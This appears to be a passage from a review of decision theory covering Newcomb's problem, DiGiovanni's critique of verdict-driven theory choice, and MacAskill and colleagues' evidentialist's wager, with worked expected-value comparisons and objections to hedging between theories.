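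The argument in *Winning isn't enough* matters less to a developer than to a philosopher. A developer chooses a program's code before the program faces any predictor, and so has a practical reason to measure success from that moment, whichever account of rational choice is right. But the developer still has to estimate which problems the program will face and how often. If other developers reason the same way, the developer must also decide whether to treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices.

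### Verdicts and reasons

Many researchers test a theory against cases instead. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and some of Ahmed's examples support EDT, and so looks for a new account that gets every case right. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that this method gets the justification backwards.

DiGiovanni imagines a clever friend who plays a dice game at a casino. The rules are too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but playing seems obviously right, so the friend concludes that the winning outcomes must be more likely. The friend has used a verdict to choose the beliefs that were supposed to support it. According to DiGiovanni, a decision theorist makes the same mistake by adopting a theory because it implies that copies should cooperate. The verdict "I should cooperate" is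 only a claim that there are decisive reasons to cooperate, and feeling strongly that it is true doesn't add to those reasons.

On this view, strong reactions to cases still help people find possible reasons, which they should then judge on their own merits. DiGiovanni's reaction to the smoking lesion is that one should smoke, seemingly because choosing well is not a matter of producing good news. DiGiovanni also reacts strongly in favour of cooperating with a copy, seemingly because the copy is logically certain to do the same, but this sounds a lot like a reason to produce good news. If nobody can explain the difference, and the independent arguments for EDT are strong enough, it may be right to accept EDT and give up the objection to managing the news.

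FDT's explanation is that the agent *is* an algorithm. DiGiovanni objects that many of FDT's supporters seem to adopt this view of the self because it leads to cooperation, when they should first establish whether people are algorithms. DiGiovanni prefers arguments like that of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is not clear why making a difference to the past would be stranger than making a difference to the future. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that a person deliberating in front of the boxes may be discovering what they had already decided. In that case their decision came before the prediction, and even CDT recommends taking one box.

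One could reply that a firm verdict may reflect a good reason that nobody can yet put into words. Demski's robots may be an example. Readers could see that the robots were choosing badly before Treutlein suggested an explanation, which was that the robots' beliefs and utilities drew on different information. People who trusted only the reasons they could already state might have missed this one.

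DiGiovanni accepts that such reasons probably exist, but doubts that verdicts are reliable evidence of them. People often react to a case and find the reason soon afterwards, as Treutlein did, so they have some practice in finding reasons quickly. But they have little experience of reasons that take years to emerge, and DiGiovanni knows of no record showing that strong verdicts usually turn out to have good reasons. A careful study of whether they do would be relevant evidence.

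The distinction between verdicts and reasons may also be less clear than it must be for the argument to work. One principle that DiGiovanni finds compelling in itself is that one should prefer an act that would certainly cause better consequences than another. In Newcomb's problem, this implies taking both boxes. If someone accepts the principle until they see that it implies identical copies should defect, they seem to have learned something about the principle. DiGiovanni could say that they have found a competing reason, the logical link between the copies, and must now weigh the two. But it is hard to see how anyone could weigh them without considering which acts each one supports.

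Some writers openly take a verdict as their starting point. The forum author SMK agrees that no neutral measure of performance exists, but takes it as an axiom that a good theory recommends cooperating with a copy. The axiom rules out CDT, and it also rules out EDT when the copies know their own strategies and randomise separately. It doesn't help in choosing between FDT and updateless EDT, or in answering someone who rejects it.

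DiGiovanni notes that the same reasoning would arguably undermine most Dutch book arguments, because they are objections to a pattern of choices rather than to any single choice. This would weaken Conitzer's case against EDT and Demski's case against CDT about equally. In DiGiovanni's view, an agent that foresees such a loss can commit in advance to avoiding it without changing its decision theory.

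### Betting on a theory one doubts

Someone who is unsure which theory is right still has to act, and might consider how much is at stake according to each. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2019) argues that an altruist who does this should usually follow EDT, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct.

In their main example, the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and each dose saves one life. The transparent box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten if the predictor, who is 99% accurate, expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Under EDT, one-boxing saves 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, two-boxing saves exactly one more life than one-boxing. An agent that gives EDT a probability of 1% and CDT 99%, and weights each difference by that probability,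 compares 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 with 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and takes both boxes.

Now suppose that N other agents face similar problems, and that the agent's taking one box raises the probability that each of them does so by r. This multiplies the evidential stakes by 1 + rN. The causal stakes stay the same, because the agent has no effect on what the others do. If c is the probability that EDT is correct, the agent should take one box if:

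c × 8.8 × (1 + rN) > (1 − c) × 1

With c at 1% and r at one percentage point, the result depends on N:

| Other agents | Evidential stakes, in lives | Weighted by 0.01 | Causal stakes, weighted by 0.99 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 | both boxes |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | either |
| 10,000 | 889 | 8.89 | 0.99 | one box |

MacAskill and colleagues consider such numbers modest, since by one estimate the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. The argument also works for FDT or any other theory that counts the choices of similar agents. It avoids a difficulty for evidential cooperation in large worlds, because it still works if the agent's choice is evidence only about people who share its values, since they save lives too. But the argument requires that the agent care about those distant lives and that enough similar agents face comparable choices. If an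 agent already knows its own strategy, its choice may also be no evidence about anyone else's.

Any agents that tend to do the opposite of what this one does would reduce the evidential stakes. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence if they balanced the agents that tend to do the same. If the opposed agents were much more numerous, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and the evidential stakes would still be larger than the causal ones.

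The calculation assumes that an agent should hedge between theories. MacAskill and colleagues support this assumption with two variants of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. EDT values taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes equally, at $990,000, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. In the second, the transparent box is empty, so CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking only the opaque box by $980,000. It seems sensible to take both boxes in the first variant and only the opaque box in the second, but neither theory alone gives a reason for both of these choices.

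In each of these variants, there is nothing to lose according to one theory, so the variants don't show that an agent should accept a loss according to the theory it thinks more likely. To support that claim, MacAskill and colleagues rely on people's reactions. For example, taking one box seems right when taking both would gain only a stick of gum and might be a sign of a million deaths. They also report a survey in which people were more likely to take one box when the evidential stakes were higher. If DiGiovanni is right about verdicts, such reactions give little support to hedging.

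Hedging also leads to a regress. An agent needs a rule for weighing EDT against CDT, but it should be unsure about that rule too, and then about the rule for weighing such rules. Under one rival rule, it would follow the theory it finds most probable, which in this case would be CDT. MacAskill and colleagues have no solution to the regress and defend only the conditional claim that if an altruist should hedge, they should usually act on EDT.

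Another objection is to the common scale, which treats a life at stake according to EDT as equal to a life at stake according to CDT. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the theories disagree about probabilities, not the value of outcomes, so both should use the same utilities. A critic may answer that this unfairly favors the theory on which more is at stake. Some philosophers raise a similar complaint about comparing theories that value total welfare with theories that value average welfare. If the two agree about a world with one person, the stakes for total welfare are a billion times larger in a world with a billion people, so the total-welfare theory always prevails.

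MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can favour CDT. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with $10,000 for charity in the transparent box and $20,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Its evil twin faces the same problem for half the money, always chooses as the agent does, and gives the winnings to a cause that does as much harm per dollar as the charity does good. The causal stakes stay at $10,000, but the twin cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800. The case shows that EDT doesn't win by definition. But they also think such cases are very rare, so their reply doesn't answer the worry that EDT will nearly always win in practice.

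The worry is greatest if the universe is infinite. MacAskill and colleagues then compare acts by their expected value in larger and larger regions around the agent. The evidential stakes grow without limit while the causal stakes stay fixed, so any probability of EDT above zero is enough for EDT to decide the choice. Changing the exchange rate between the theories would not help, as long as the rate is finite. This way of comparing infinite worlds is open to dispute, because moving the same people to different places, with their welfare unchanged, can reverse the ranking. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the alternatives leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare. Some readers will take the result as a reason to distrust hedging, since hedging would let any theory with unlimited stakes govern what a person does, however unlikely they thought the theory was.
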